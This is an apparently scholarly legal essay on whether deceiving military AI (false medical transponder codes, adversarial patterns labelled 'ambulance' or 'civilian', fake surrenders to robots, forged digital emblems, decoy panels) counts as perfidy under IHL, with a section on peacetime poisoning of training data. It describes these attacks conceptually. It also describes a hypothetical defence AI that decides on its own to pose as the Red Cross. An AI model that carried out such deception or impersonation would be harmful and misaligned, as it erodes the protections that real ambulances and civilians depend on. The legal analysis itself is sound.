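Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei base their argument in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) on a fuller example. At dusk, an AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes and move like an evacuation convoy, and their digital signatures match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts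 the classification and withholds permission to strike.

The vehicles are uncrewed carriers. A few minutes later they release loitering munitions, which kill some of the defenders.

Most of the conditions in Article 37 are easy to satisfy here. IHL protects medical transports, the false codes simulated that protection, and the plan depended on betraying it. The deaths followed from the deception, since the defenders' weapons would otherwise have been free to fire. But no person looked at the convoy and believed it was carrying patients. Whether the killing was perfidious depends on whether the software's decision to hold fire can substitute for that belief.

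White and colleagues limit their argument to deliberate deception. One side must simulate a protected signal, aim it at the other side's recognition system, cause that system to hold back as the law requires, and exploit its restraint to harm people. The relevant intent is that of the people who designed, deployed or directed the deceiving system, so the argument doesn't require a machine to intend anything.

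### The pacemaker that divided the Tallinn experts

The dispute predates the convoy example. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on rules of engagement, classed it as perfidy to make enemy information systems identify American military targets as neutral. The Tallinn experts later disagreed over a more unusual case.

In the experts' example, an enemy commander has a pacemaker. The attackers write malware that identifies itself as coming from a legitimate medical source. The enemy's computer network accepts the malware, which disrupts the pacemaker and gives the commander a heart attack. Most of the experts considered this perfidy because the attackers had betrayed the confidence of the enemy's computer system. The minority replied that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

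The US Marine Corps lawyer Sean Price defended the minority view in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020). He tested his position by changing the example so that the malware poses as a routine update from the pacemaker's civilian manufacturer.

- In scenario A, the pacemaker installs the update automatically.
- In scenario B, the owner has to approve it on a smartphone.
- In scenario C, the owner has chosen to approve updates personally, but the malware changes this setting and installs itself.

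The malware and the deaths are the same in each scenario, but Price considers only scenario B perfidy, because it is the only one in which the attacker fools a person. He concedes that this seems arbitrary, but argues that the rule punishes a particular kind of deception and not the killing itself, since the commander was a lawful target. If no person was deceived, he says, the killing did not weaken trust between people.

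Scenario C is the most awkward for him, because the attacker escapes a rule by depriving the owner of a chance to detect the trick. The rule would have applied if the owner had kept that chance and still fallen for the trick.

But the pacemaker is a poor test of the general question, for a reason Price himself gives. Its software installs any update that meets certain technical conditions, without checking whether IHL protects the sender. The weapons in the convoy case hold fire because somebody programmed them to spare medical vehicles. One could therefore reject the Tallinn majority's view of the pacemaker and still conclude that the convoy was perfidious.

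### The case for human confidence

The strongest support for the human-only reading is the text of Article 37. It refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and Price argues that a computer stores and processes information without believing it. He adds that the rule forbids killing, injuring or capturing the adversary, which are things one does to people, while equipment can only be destroyed or seized.

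Criminal law supports him. The Elements of Crimes, which help the International Criminal Court interpret its statute, require that the accused "invited the confidence or belief of one or more persons". American law on military commissions uses the same phrase and also requires the accused to have used that confidence to kill, injure or capture "such person or persons", which seems to mean that the person deceived must also be the victim. That rule is narrower than the Tallinn experts' email example implies, and under it a prosecutor would struggle to prove perfidy in the convoy case even if a commander had seen the false label.

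But these provisions define crimes, and a state can break Article 37 without any individual being guilty of one. The argument from the word "adversary" is also weaker than it appears. Price accepts that the word can mean anything from one soldier to an entire fighting force. A fighting force has no mind of its own and learns about the battlefield through its people and equipment. The word "believe" is a more serious obstacle to treating the deception of a machine as perfidy.

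Price also objects on practical grounds that a rule against feigning civilian status to a computer could outlaw most cyber weapons, because malware usually avoids detection by imitating the civilian code around it. He predicts that states would ignore such a rule. He also warns that software designers could manipulate it by programming a system to record "Update accepted due to civilian, non-combatant status", even though this message would not change how the system made its decision.

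His last argument is about who should bear the risk. The law lets an army use the enemy's passwords and codes because the enemy can be expected to guard and change them. Price thinks armies should guard their computer systems in the same way. But he explains that the law treats flags and emblems differently because they can't work if their users hide them or keep changing them. A medical transponder code, like a red cross, has to be recognisable to the enemy, so the defenders in the convoy case can't protect themselves by keeping it secret. This argument therefore fits the pacemaker case far better than the convoy case.

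Before they co-wrote the convoy article with White, Kwik and Velenczei had both leaned toward the human-only reading. In 2024 Kwik considered treating a weapon as an extension of its user's will, so that fooling the weapon would mean fooling the user. He preferred the view that Article 37 refers to a human, and that machines "are just executing their programming". In August 2025 Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible", though she noted an emerging debate about whether the law should recognise a machine's decisions as a form of belief. The June 2026 convoy article takes the opposite position on existing law without explaining the change.

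### The case for functional reliance

White and colleagues accept that software neither believes nor trusts, but argue that it can still rely on a signal in the legally relevant sense if the signal causes it to give the protection the law requires. They call this functional reliance. On this view, a drone that holds its fire because it detects a red cross has relied on the emblem just as a human sentry would, even if it processes the emblem differently.

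The argument that deceiving a machine can be perfidy rests on the purpose of Article 37, which is to let soldiers respect surrenders and ambulances without being killed for it. If sparing ambulances regularly got soldiers killed, they would stop doing it, and the wounded would suffer. The same could happen when software makes the decision, because armies could reprogram it to stop sparing ambulances.

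This leads to what White and colleagues call a compliance paradox. A weapon that reliably recognises protected vehicles is also one the enemy can reliably stop with a false signal. If the law permitted this deception, the armies that had programmed their weapons most carefully would be the easiest to exploit, and they would have a reason to remove the safeguards. The enemy could also repeat the deception on a large scale. Human perfidy needs willing participants, whereas one false signal might work against every weapon running the same model.

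Some writers suggest that machines should be harder to deceive in this way because they feel no pity for the wounded. White and colleagues answer that machines are vulnerable because they apply their rules consistently. An opponent can study how a machine responds and plan around it.

The paradox is a prediction about incentives, and White and colleagues offer no example of an army that has removed such safeguards. But Price, on the other side of the debate, makes nearly the same prediction. He imagines soldiers wearing stickers that people can't see but an autonomous weapon classifies as a red cross. He thinks armies might respond by abandoning weapons that distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do, or by relaxing the standards in their software. He proposes extending the rules on emblems to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine, without changing the rule on perfidy.

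*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) also favours new rules. It proposes "Protective AI", which would call off a strike if it recognised a protected object that the human operator had missed. It says "new legal restrictions related to perfidy" should address cases where an enemy deliberately causes such a system to detect protection where none exists.

An extended emblem rule would cover the stickers and probably the convoy. It would not help when a protection has no emblem, as with most civilians and with a soldier who surrenders by raising his hands. In those cases, it matters whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy.

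The current wording more naturally supports the human-only reading, particularly in a criminal trial. The functional-reliance reading better serves the rule's purpose, but it rests more on that purpose than on the text, so it would be much stronger if states endorsed it in their military manuals or official positions.

### Who is deceived and who is harmed

The two readings disagree about only one of the four possible combinations:

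| | People are killed, injured or captured | Only machines are destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| **A person is deceived** | Breach of Article 37 on both readings | No breach on either reading |
| **Only a machine is deceived** | Breach under functional reliance, but not on the human-only reading | No breach on either reading |

The table assumes the other conditions are met. The right-hand column follows from the requirement that the act kill, injure or capture someone. Henderson and colleagues point out that Article 37 does not cover otherwise perfidious acts that destroy only a building or a car, and CCDCOE applies the same limit to cyber operations.

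Suppose the munitions from the false medical convoy had hit only uncrewed rocket launchers. The attackers would have used the same deception and benefited from the same restraint, but Article 37 would not forbid it, even if a human officer had read the codes and ordered the launchers to hold fire. Sending false medical codes could still break the rules on protective signals, which don't require a victim.

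Functional reliance therefore fills less of the gap than it seems to. If armies replace more of their front-line soldiers with robots, more deceptions will fall in the right-hand column. Each could still lead the side that lost its robots to ignore medical signals, with the same consequences for real ambulances. States could prevent that through the law of perfidy only by extending the ban to the destruction of equipment, which neither reading proposes.

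### Capture and customary law

States also disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits capturing an adversary by perfidy, but the United States does not accept that customary law does. Most of the Tallinn experts took the same view as the United States, while the ICRC holds that custom forbids perfidious capture too. Henderson and colleagues call the customary position unclear.

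Whether the law forbids perfidious capture could matter to a 2008 operation in Colombia. Government forces used a white helicopter and a cover story about a humanitarian organisation to recover hostages from the FARC rebels, and captured rebel leaders in the process. This was a civil war, so Article 37 did not apply as treaty law, and the separate protocol on civil wars does not mention perfidy. If custom forbids perfidious capture, as the ICRC believes, the humanitarian disguise was open to challenge on that ground. The American view is that custom does not forbid it, which would rule out that challenge.

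A robotic version would raise both disputes. Suppose the false medical convoy carried soldiers, who surrounded a command post while its automated defences held fire and took the staff prisoner without firing a shot. A lawyer could call this a breach of the perfidy rule only by accepting functional reliance and, if the Protocol did not apply, the ICRC's view of customary law.

For states outside the Protocol, the main treaty rule is still Article 23 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbids killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously". Price concedes that this word is broad enough to include deceiving a computer, but he considers it too vague to settle the matter. He also observes that states have not used cyber weapons in war often enough to give the word an accepted meaning in that context. The vagueness leaves the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, more room than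 a party would have to condemn or defend such a deception.

### A meaningless pattern that produces "medical"

The false convoy sent codes that a person could also have recognised. White and colleagues consider a variation in which the vehicles broadcast what seems to be random noise, which the enemy's software classifies as a sign of a medical convoy. Designing such a signal is much like creating a pattern that fools a camera. A military network could similarly imitate the traffic of a humanitarian organisation without displaying its name or emblem.

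On the human-only reading this is not perfidy, since nobody could have recognised the noise as a claim to protection. Under functional reliance it can be, if the attackers designed the noise to produce that classification and then exploited the result. Kwik's distinction between specific and agnostic false negatives helps to identify that intent. An attacker seeking a specific false negative wants the weapon to output "civilian" or "Red Cross", and so intends to exploit a legal protection. If the attacker wants any output except "soldier", the false negative is agnostic, and the weapon may produce the same protected label by accident without the attacker ever finding out.

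The reason the weapon holds fire also matters. Suppose a tank carries a painted pattern, and the drone overhead attacks anything that scores above 0.9 for "tank":

| Effect of the pattern on the software | Why the drone holds fire | Result under functional reliance, if the tank then kills people |
|---|---|---|
| The "tank" score falls to 0.6 | It has found no target | Camouflage |
| The top label becomes "civilian lorry" | It has found no tank, and the new label changes nothing | Unclear, even if the designers of the pattern wanted that label |
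| The top label becomes "ambulance", and a rule forbids strikes on ambulances | It is giving legal protection | Perfidy, if the designers of the pattern wanted that label |

A drone that only looks for listed targets and ignores everything else doesn't hold fire because a person or object is legally protected. It can miss a disguised tank, but the tank's crew hasn't exploited any such restraint. Functional reliance therefore mainly benefits armies that have programmed their weapons to recognise protected people and objects, which suits the purpose of the rule.

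However, the Protocol's presumption of civilian status might lead a careful designer to program a weapon to label every doubtful figure "civilian". Any soldier in effective camouflage would then receive a protected label. If the label alone determined perfidy, the fielding side could turn ordinary camouflage into perfidy through its choice of software settings, much as Price feared with his log entries. The test therefore has to include what the interfering side was trying to imitate. A net that hides a soldier's outline doesn't imitate a civilian, even if the software labels the soldier as one.

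### An operator who trusts the label

Many weapons will show an operator how they have classified a target before they fire. If false codes make the screen read "medical convoy" and the operator cancels the strike, a human has been deceived, and Kwik thinks perfidy is then easier to argue. Velenczei likewise finds belief easier to establish when a person operates the system remotely. The operator can be deceived without seeing the codes, just as the reader of a forged email can be deceived without seeing the forger.

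Under the human-only reading, whether a commander has committed perfidy depends on the enemy's staffing. The same convoy could send the same codes and kill the same number of people, but this would be perfidy only if somebody was watching the screen, which the commander may have no way to know. It's also unclear whether intending to fool the enemy's software would be enough for perfidy if a person unexpectedly read the label too.

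How much the operator has to do is also uncertain. In Price's scenario B, the pacemaker's owner makes a definite choice to accept the update, but an operator who confirms dozens of classifications an hour may barely read them. The software might also hold fire by itself, and an officer who learns of the supposed medical convoy afterwards might then decide not to put the troops on alert. That officer has been deceived, and the decision may have contributed to the deaths. The convoy in the original example attacked "unprepared defenders", so even on the human-only reading an investigator should ask what those defenders had heard about the convoy.

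Lawyers could also argue that the convoy deceived the commander who activated the weapon. He instructed it to spare medical vehicles, relying on medical signals being genuine. This argument would bring the convoy within the human-only reading without assuming that software can believe anything. But the commander trusted medical signals in general and had never heard of this convoy. A court would have to decide whether the convoy "invited" a confidence that he had formed weeks before.

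### Surrendering to a robot

Feigned surrender is the classic form of perfidy, and machines may be especially poor at recognising it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) recounts the objection that autonomous weapons can't recognise the subtle cues that distinguish active combatants from people trying to surrender. The Protective AI paper describes trials of software meant to identify surrender. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, calls recognising surrender a hard problem for robots. He argues that weapons without this ability could still be ethical if they strike soon after launch, because their targets then have hardly any chance to surrender. He expects weapons that operate for long periods to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

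Velenczei discusses a scenario from Boothby in which a weapon is programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy exploits this to attack personnel. The outcome depends on what happens after the robot stops shooting. Suppose three soldiers raise their hands in front of an armed robot, and it holds fire.

If they blow up the robot and leave, there is no breach of Article 37 on either reading, because nobody has died. If they walk past it and shoot the engineers sheltering behind it, the case is the same as the convoy's, and the two readings give different results. If the robot reports a surrender, a human commander sends a patrol to collect the prisoners, and the prisoners shoot the patrol, it is perfidy on both readings. This last case closely resembles the Tallinn Manual's email example, with the robot passing on the false message.

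A robot that can't recognise surrender can't be fooled by a fake one, but it may shoot people who are really giving up. If perfidy requires deceiving a human, then the better a robot becomes at recognising surrender, the more the enemy can gain by faking it without breaking the perfidy rule. The rules on emblems might cover a false white flag, but they would not cover raised hands. An army that lost engineers to fake surrenders would be tempted to switch surrender recognition off, and the next soldiers to surrender in good faith could then be killed.

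## False emblems, enemy signals and simulated civilians

A force that uses false medical codes to get its vehicles past a drone, and then destroys only robots, doesn't breach the perfidy rule, because it hasn't killed, injured or captured anyone. It may still break the law, because Additional Protocol I has separate rules on emblems, flags and uniforms, and some of these forbid misuse whatever the result.

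### Protective emblems

Article 38 forbids "improper use" of the red cross, the red crescent and the other emblems, signs and signals in the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, such as the civil defence sign. It also forbids armies from deliberately misusing other internationally recognised protective signs, including the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property. Nobody may use the United Nations emblem without the UN's permission.

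The ICRC defines misuse of the red cross or red crescent as any use that IHL does not expressly authorise. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition lorry therefore misuses the emblem even if no enemy sees it. Price calls the ban on misuse absolute, following the ICRC's commentary. Kwik and Wiese infer in their Lieber Institute article that it probably makes no difference whether the misuse deceives a person or a machine.

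| Rule | What the deception imitates | Must it deceive someone? | Must it lead to death, injury or capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37 (perfidy) | Any protection under IHL, with or without an emblem | Yes, and lawyers dispute whether a machine is enough | Yes |
| Article 38 | A recognised protective emblem, sign or signal | No | No |
| Article 39(1) | A neutral state's flag, military emblem, insignia or uniform | No | No |
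| Article 39(2) | The enemy's flag, military emblem, insignia or uniform | No | No, but the rule applies only in certain situations |

The penalties differ too. States must prosecute perfidious use of the red cross as a grave breach of the Protocol only if the offender acts wilfully and causes death or serious injury. Using the painted ammunition lorry is unlawful, but it is not a grave breach unless it leads to such harm.

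### Enemy uniforms and friend-or-foe codes

Article 39(1) bans any use of neutral flags and uniforms in an armed conflict, so a drone may not carry the markings of a neutral air force even on a reconnaissance flight. Article 39(2) is less strict about enemy flags and uniforms, forbidding their use only during attacks or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations".

On the broad reading, which follows this wording, soldiers may not wear enemy uniforms even to slip through enemy lines. On the narrow reading, they break the rule only if they wear the uniforms in support of an attack. The narrow reading suits the United States, which relies on the Hague Regulations of 1907. The Regulations forbid only "improper use" of enemy uniforms and don't define the term. CCDCOE's *Misuse of established indicators* cites authorities for both readings, including a manual on air and missile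 warfare. Some of the manual's experts thought any use of an enemy uniform to deceive was improper, whether before or after an attack.

Armies also identify their own aircraft electronically. A friend-or-foe system sends a coded radio signal, and transponders on friendly aircraft send back the correct reply. If the interfering side copies a captured transponder and fits the copies to its bombers so that the enemy's autonomous air defences let them through, this is probably lawful on both readings, even if the bombers then attack. Article 39(2) doesn't mention codes, and an encrypted reply works like a password, which the law allows forces to use even when it belongs to the enemy.

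Visible markings are a harder case. Suppose an army paints white triangles on its vehicles and trains its drones not to attack anything that carries one. If the triangle is a military emblem, an enemy tank that copies it breaks Article 39(2) on both readings when it attacks, while an enemy supply lorry that copies it breaks the rule only on the broad reading. If the vehicles instead carry a pattern designed so that the software classifies it as the triangle but people see random blotches, it is doubtful that either is using an enemy emblem.

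### Signals for medical transport

Medical units have had machine-readable signals for decades. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that the ICRC concluded in the 1970s that a visual emblem alone could no longer give effective protection. Annex I of the Protocol therefore added light and radio signals, and allows medical aircraft to identify themselves by radar transponder.

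Article 38 covers "signals" as well as emblems, so these electronic signs have the same protection as a painted cross. A bomber that transmits a code reserved for medical aircraft breaks the rule even if only an automated air defence system receives the code. The flashing blue light is less clear-cut because Annex I reserves it for medical aircraft, but other vehicles and ships may use it unless the warring parties agree otherwise. A drone that spared every vehicle with a flashing blue light would also spare police cars, and an army could exploit this without necessarily misusing a protective signal.

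Software can also look for the painted cross. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* shows a standard detector finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This demonstrates that the task is possible but doesn't measure how often the detector would fail in smoke, at night or from a steep angle.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that hospitals run radar beacons that weapons can detect. An approaching weapon would work out the beacon's position, look it up in a database of protected sites, and send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag answered, the weapon would turn away. The separate checks would make the signal harder to fake, but the weapon would need satellite navigation, a link to the database and a clear radio channel. Jamming over a city could block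 all three and drown out the hospital's beacon as well.

Hinck and colleagues suggest doing the reverse for people on the move, by putting a tag in every portable weapon and treating anyone without a tag as protected. They accept that all nations would have to cooperate. A soldier could also gain protection by removing the tag, and Article 38 would not forbid that, because the soldier would not be displaying any emblem.

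### Domain names and network addresses

Price reports that the Tallinn Manual experts could not agree on whether emailing from a false "@icrc.org" address breaks the emblem rule. The address suggests that the sender belongs to a protected organisation, but the message need not contain a red cross. Kwik and Wiese list domain names, network gateways, IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) and metadata as indicators whose status is open to debate.

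The text favours the strict view, since neither the Conventions nor the Protocol provides for a domain name as a protective sign. A lawyer could argue that "icrc.org" is one of the other "internationally recognized" signs in Article 38, but then the rule would prohibit only deliberate misuse. Price would prefer states to extend the rule to any "apparently authoritative" indication of protected status.

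The protection applies despite disagreement about the marker. D'Cunha and Vignati stress that deleting or encrypting a hospital's patient data violates IHL even if data is not an "object" and the operation is not an attack. But a hacker has to recognise a hospital's server to spare it, and there is currently no agreed sign to look for.

### How a digital emblem would work

Since 2020 the ICRC has worked with research institutions on such a sign. It has chosen a design called ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem), which relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Only the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. Based on Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, a hospital could mark a server in four steps:

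1. The hospital writes a short file, the emblem, which gives the server's domain name or IP address and the dates on which the emblem starts and expires. It signs the file with its secret key.
2. An authority, such as a government, signs a second file called an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems.
3. The hospital makes both files available, for example through the domain name system, which works like the internet's address book.
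4. Before attacking the server, the other side's software fetches the files and checks the signatures, the dates and the address.

Copying the emblem and changing the address invalidates the signature, and a forger who signs a new emblem with a new key lacks endorsement from a recognised authority. The emblem in Linker's example expires after about a month, so a stolen file would not work for long.

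The software grades the result by who signed and whether it already trusts one of the keys. Linker suggests that military units could trust the keys of their own state or its allies. In a war, however, an enemy hospital may have an endorsement only from its own government. The ICRC does not want a central body to control the emblem, so each side would have to decide how far to trust the other's endorsements.

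An attacker must also be able to check for the emblem secretly. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the hospital's side could detect the check, it could use the emblem as an intrusion alarm, and attackers would then stop checking. The draft also requires that a hospital be able to remove its emblem, because it might attract attackers who don't respect the law.

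The certificate proves that an authorised body has marked an address, but not that everything using the address is medical. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest administrator could give a military computer the hospital's address, or route its traffic through the hospital's server. The military computer would then appear protected to an outsider. Article 38 would prohibit this if it covers the digital emblem.

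Liskij and colleagues propose using secure hardware inside the protected computer to add a fresh proof to every encrypted connection. Their prototype took about 144 milliseconds per connection. But an attacker can be sure which machine the proof comes from only if they already have a program running secretly on it. The method could stop a hacker who has broken into a hospital's computers from doing damage there, but a drone could not use it to check whether a lorry is an ambulance.

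### Tests, standards and state support

The ICRC presented a prototype of the emblem on 9 July 2026 at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reported that several national Red Cross societies had already tested it and that the next phase of testing would take several years. Kwik and Wiese report that the emblem was also tested at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre. Neither account gives results, so these tests don't show whether attackers would respect the emblem.

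Technical standards for digital emblems are at an early stage. Ermert reports in *DIEM* that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's main standards, postponed the work in late 2024 because participants disagreed about who should benefit. Its working group started in July 2025. Under the charter in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must finish a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol. The requirements were due for final comments in November 2025 but were still a draft in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union began two technical reports on digital emblems in December 2025.

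The IETF group is starting only with things that have a domain name, and its charter excludes short-range methods such as Bluetooth. The first standard will therefore mainly help network defenders and hackers, although an internet-connected autonomous weapon could in principle use it to look up a hospital's server.

In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes all 196 parties to the Geneva Conventions, adopted a resolution by consensus that encourages the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem, but states have not committed themselves to the project. States could give the emblem full legal force by amending Annex I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. Amending Annex I would not bind states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States and Israel.

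Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, told Swissinfo that this legal step would allow the existing emblem rules to apply "fully" to the digital emblem, including the duty to suppress the misuse of that emblem to shield military systems. Until then, an army that forged a digital emblem could argue that it had not misused any emblem the treaties recognise. The argument would be weaker if the forged file displayed or named the red cross.

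### Software that learns to pose as the Red Cross

Kwik and Wiese imagine a self-taught network-defence system that could misuse the red cross without any human ordering it to. Its developers give it only a goal, such as minimising successful intrusions. It could learn from past data on attacks and from the many websites that explain the ICRC's protected status. If it can also set up decoys, it may create a fake ICRC website to disguise the network. Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible but give no example of it happening.

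They argue that the operators' ignorance would probably not excuse the disguise, because Article 38 is absolute. To support this, they quote a legal commentary, according to which any improper use of the symbols is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". But this passage shows only that the deception need not succeed, and doesn't settle whether someone has to intend it.

The wording of Article 38 gives their conclusion better support. It forbids armies to "misuse deliberately" the flag of truce or the cultural property emblem, but its sentence on the red cross omits "deliberately". If the difference is meaningful, a state whose software displays an emblem that nobody planned to use breaks the rule if the emblem is a red cross, but might not if it is the cultural property emblem. An operator who did not know about the display would still be hard to convict of a crime. If operators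 notice the disguise and leave it running, the misuse is deliberate with either emblem.

Kwik and Wiese think that software may lawfully pose as a civilian company's network if it is used only for defence, because this resembles camouflage and harms nobody. Posing as an enemy network would break Article 39(2) on the broad reading but not on the narrow one.

Developers could reduce the risk by giving the software a list of domains, signs and addresses that it must never imitate. Kwik and Wiese note that combining such limits with trial-and-error learning is technically difficult. A list would also miss subtler imitations, such as copied traffic patterns. Kwik and Wiese add that software is very unlikely to be able to fake a certificate-based emblem, so a copied website would not fool attackers who checked for one.

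### Civilians who are not there

Most civilians have no emblem, so Articles 38 and 39 don't stop an army from simulating them. Suppose an ammunition depot stands alone in a field, and the enemy's drones abort a strike if they detect more than five civilians near the target. The guards put up panels with a printed pattern that the drones' software labels "civilian". A drone counts 30 civilians and turns away, although no civilians are there.

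Kwik lists human shielding and perfidy as countermeasures that IHL prohibits. Article 51(7) of the Protocol forbids a party to use the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from military operations. Like human shielding, the guards' deception uses the enemy's concern for civilians to protect a military target. The drone responds as it would if the guards had brought 30 villagers to the depot.

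The trick could also endanger real civilians later. Suppose drones abort 100 strikes because they detect crowds, and the side that launched them learns that 80 of the crowds were fake. If it switches off the rule that makes the drones abort, it will destroy the 80 targets with fake crowds but also strike 20 crowds of real civilians. White and colleagues feared the same incentive to remove safeguards in the case of the false medical convoy.

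But the text of Article 51(7) concerns the presence and movements of civilians, and the field contains none. Human shielding is unlawful mainly because it puts people in the line of fire, and the panels put nobody there. The panels also resemble ordinary decoys, which are lawful ruses. If the guards had to choose between using panels and using villagers, the law should strongly encourage them to use panels.

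Functional reliance doesn't fill this gap. Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence, so one can at least argue that software has something equivalent. Article 51(7) depends on where civilians are, and a false reading in a drone doesn't change that. The better view is that simulated civilians alone are not human shields, but small changes to the facts can alter the result:

| What the drone detects | Who is at the depot | Is it human shielding? |
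|---|---|---|
| 30 civilians | Nobody | Probably not |
| 30 civilians | 30 soldiers in patterned uniforms | No, but it may be perfidy if they go on to kill |
| 30 civilians | Three farmers, whose number the panels inflate | Arguable, because the guards are exploiting the presence of real people |
| 30 civilians | 30 villagers whom the guards brought there | Yes |

The farmers are the hardest case. If they work in the field every day and the guards did nothing to keep them there, the panels may make them safer by keeping the drones away. But the guards are still using the farmers' presence to protect the depot, and if the enemy realizes the panels are fake, it may wrongly conclude that the farmers are fake too.

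Perfidy is still possible when nobody is there. Suppose the panels surround a rocket launcher instead of a depot, and the launcher survives to kill enemy soldiers. The guards have made the enemy's drone act as if it were obliged to protect civilians, which comes close to the wording of Article 37. A prosecutor would still have to show that deceiving a machine is enough and that the deception caused the deaths. Causation would be easier to show if the launcher fired minutes after the deception rather than the following week.

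The guards must also consider where the drone will go next. If they know that it will look for another target and that the nearest one is beside a village, the duty of constant care requires them to consider the danger to the villagers before they put up the panels.

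## Data corrupted before a war begins

IHL applies to guards who put up panels to simulate civilians because they do so during a war. But the best time to poison training data may be years before any fighting, because new false pictures have no effect once developers have stopped training the model. Kwik points out that an opponent may only have to leave tampered data on the internet and wait for careless developers to collect it.

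Suppose State B's army paints a white stripe along the side of its supply lorries. In 2027, in peacetime, State A's intelligence service uploads several hundred photographs of striped lorries, labelled "rocket launcher", to a public image collection hosted in a third country. A company that makes drones for State B downloads the collection in 2028 and trains a model on it. The two states go to war in 2031, and State B's drones start destroying State B's own lorries. The drones also hit civilian lorries with a white stripe and kill the drivers.

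An aid organisation has used the same collection to train software that warns its convoys about military vehicles near the road. In an unrelated war, the software misidentifies harmless lorries as military vehicles and sends food deliveries on long detours around them.

The example assumes that the company's checks miss the false labels and that the model learns them. This is far from certain, because poisoning experiments on image detectors have had mixed results.

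### Why later deaths do not bring the upload under IHL

Most of IHL applies only once an armed conflict exists. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, quotes the general principle that a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it "at the time the act occurs". The rules on attacks did not bind State A in 2027, so the upload could not breach them. The deaths in 2031 don't change this, because under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a breach normally happens when the state performs the act, "even if its effects continue". Similarly, in criminal law, an act is a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict.

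A few IHL duties apply in peacetime. States party to Additional Protocol I must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare, but it is doubtful that mislabelled photographs are any of these. Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* explains that US policy requires reviews of cyber weapons, but that the US manual does not treat all cyber capabilities as weapons. Article 58(c) affects where a state builds its bases before a war, but it protects only civilians under that state's control, and State B's lorry drivers are not under State A's control.

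Lubin argues that the duty of constant care applies in peace as well as war, a reading he calls progressive. He also argues that Article 58 could one day restrict capabilities that a state plants abroad, which he calls untested. The text of Article 57(1) weighs against his reading of constant care because it covers "the conduct of military operations", a phrase that does not naturally describe an intelligence officer uploading pictures in peacetime.

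States broadly agree that existing law governs military AI throughout its life cycle, according to Articles of War's *CyCon 2025 Series*. This suggests they think the law also applies in the years before a war, but it doesn't show that State A broke any particular rule.

The timing matters less in a long war. If a party poisons data in the fourth year of a war to sabotage the drones its enemy will field in the fifth, IHL already applies when it acts. Samuel White, who co-wrote the argument about the false medical convoy, accepts in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that such an operation may be an attack if the party should expect it to cause injury or damage. Some states might disagree. Bobenrieth and Watts note that the US manual lists planting malicious code among the cyber operations that might not count as attacks.

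### Peacetime rules applied to the image collection

State B's most obvious complaint would be that State A violated its sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts states' positions on cyber operations into three groups. France and the 55-member African Union consider any unauthorised access to computer systems in another state's territory a violation. Japan and most Western states look for physical damage, loss of function or interference with a function of government. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

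Kurosaki argues that the French and African view deals best with poisoning, because the violation occurs at the moment of intrusion and the victim need not prove harm that may stay hidden for years. This argument is convincing if a hacker breaks into the drone company's server and changes the labels. It doesn't help State B in the example, because State A never entered State B's systems. The company itself fetched the pictures from a site that invites the public to upload them. The country that hosts the site might argue that false labels broke the site's terms and made State A's access unauthorised, but this would greatly stretch a rule about intrusion.

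Under the Japanese and Western view, State B could argue that its model had lost function, or that State A had interfered with national defence, which is plainly a function of government. Kurosaki replies that it is debatable whether a hidden fault counts as loss of function, and that nobody can prove the fault exists until it appears. State B would therefore have had no usable complaint before 2031, unless it had found the fault earlier.

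The rule of non-intervention forbids states to coerce each other in matters each may decide for itself, such as how to arm its forces. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, apply it to a possible American operation to poison the data behind China's AI programme. They summarise their chapter in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. In their view, whether the operation is coercive depends mainly on whether the United States intends to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They think corrupting data is not coercive in itself, and that it matters little whether the data is public or private.

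State A wants State B's drones to misfire and keeps the poisoning secret, so it isn't pressing State B to decide anything. Kurosaki likewise concludes that covert poisoning falls outside Britain's version of the rule. State A would come closer to coercion if it announced that it had poisoned State B's models and would keep doing so until State B gave up autonomous weapons. State B could argue that even secret poisoning deprives it of a prerogative by taking away control over how its own weapons work, and Corn and Jensen's wording leaves some room for this argument.

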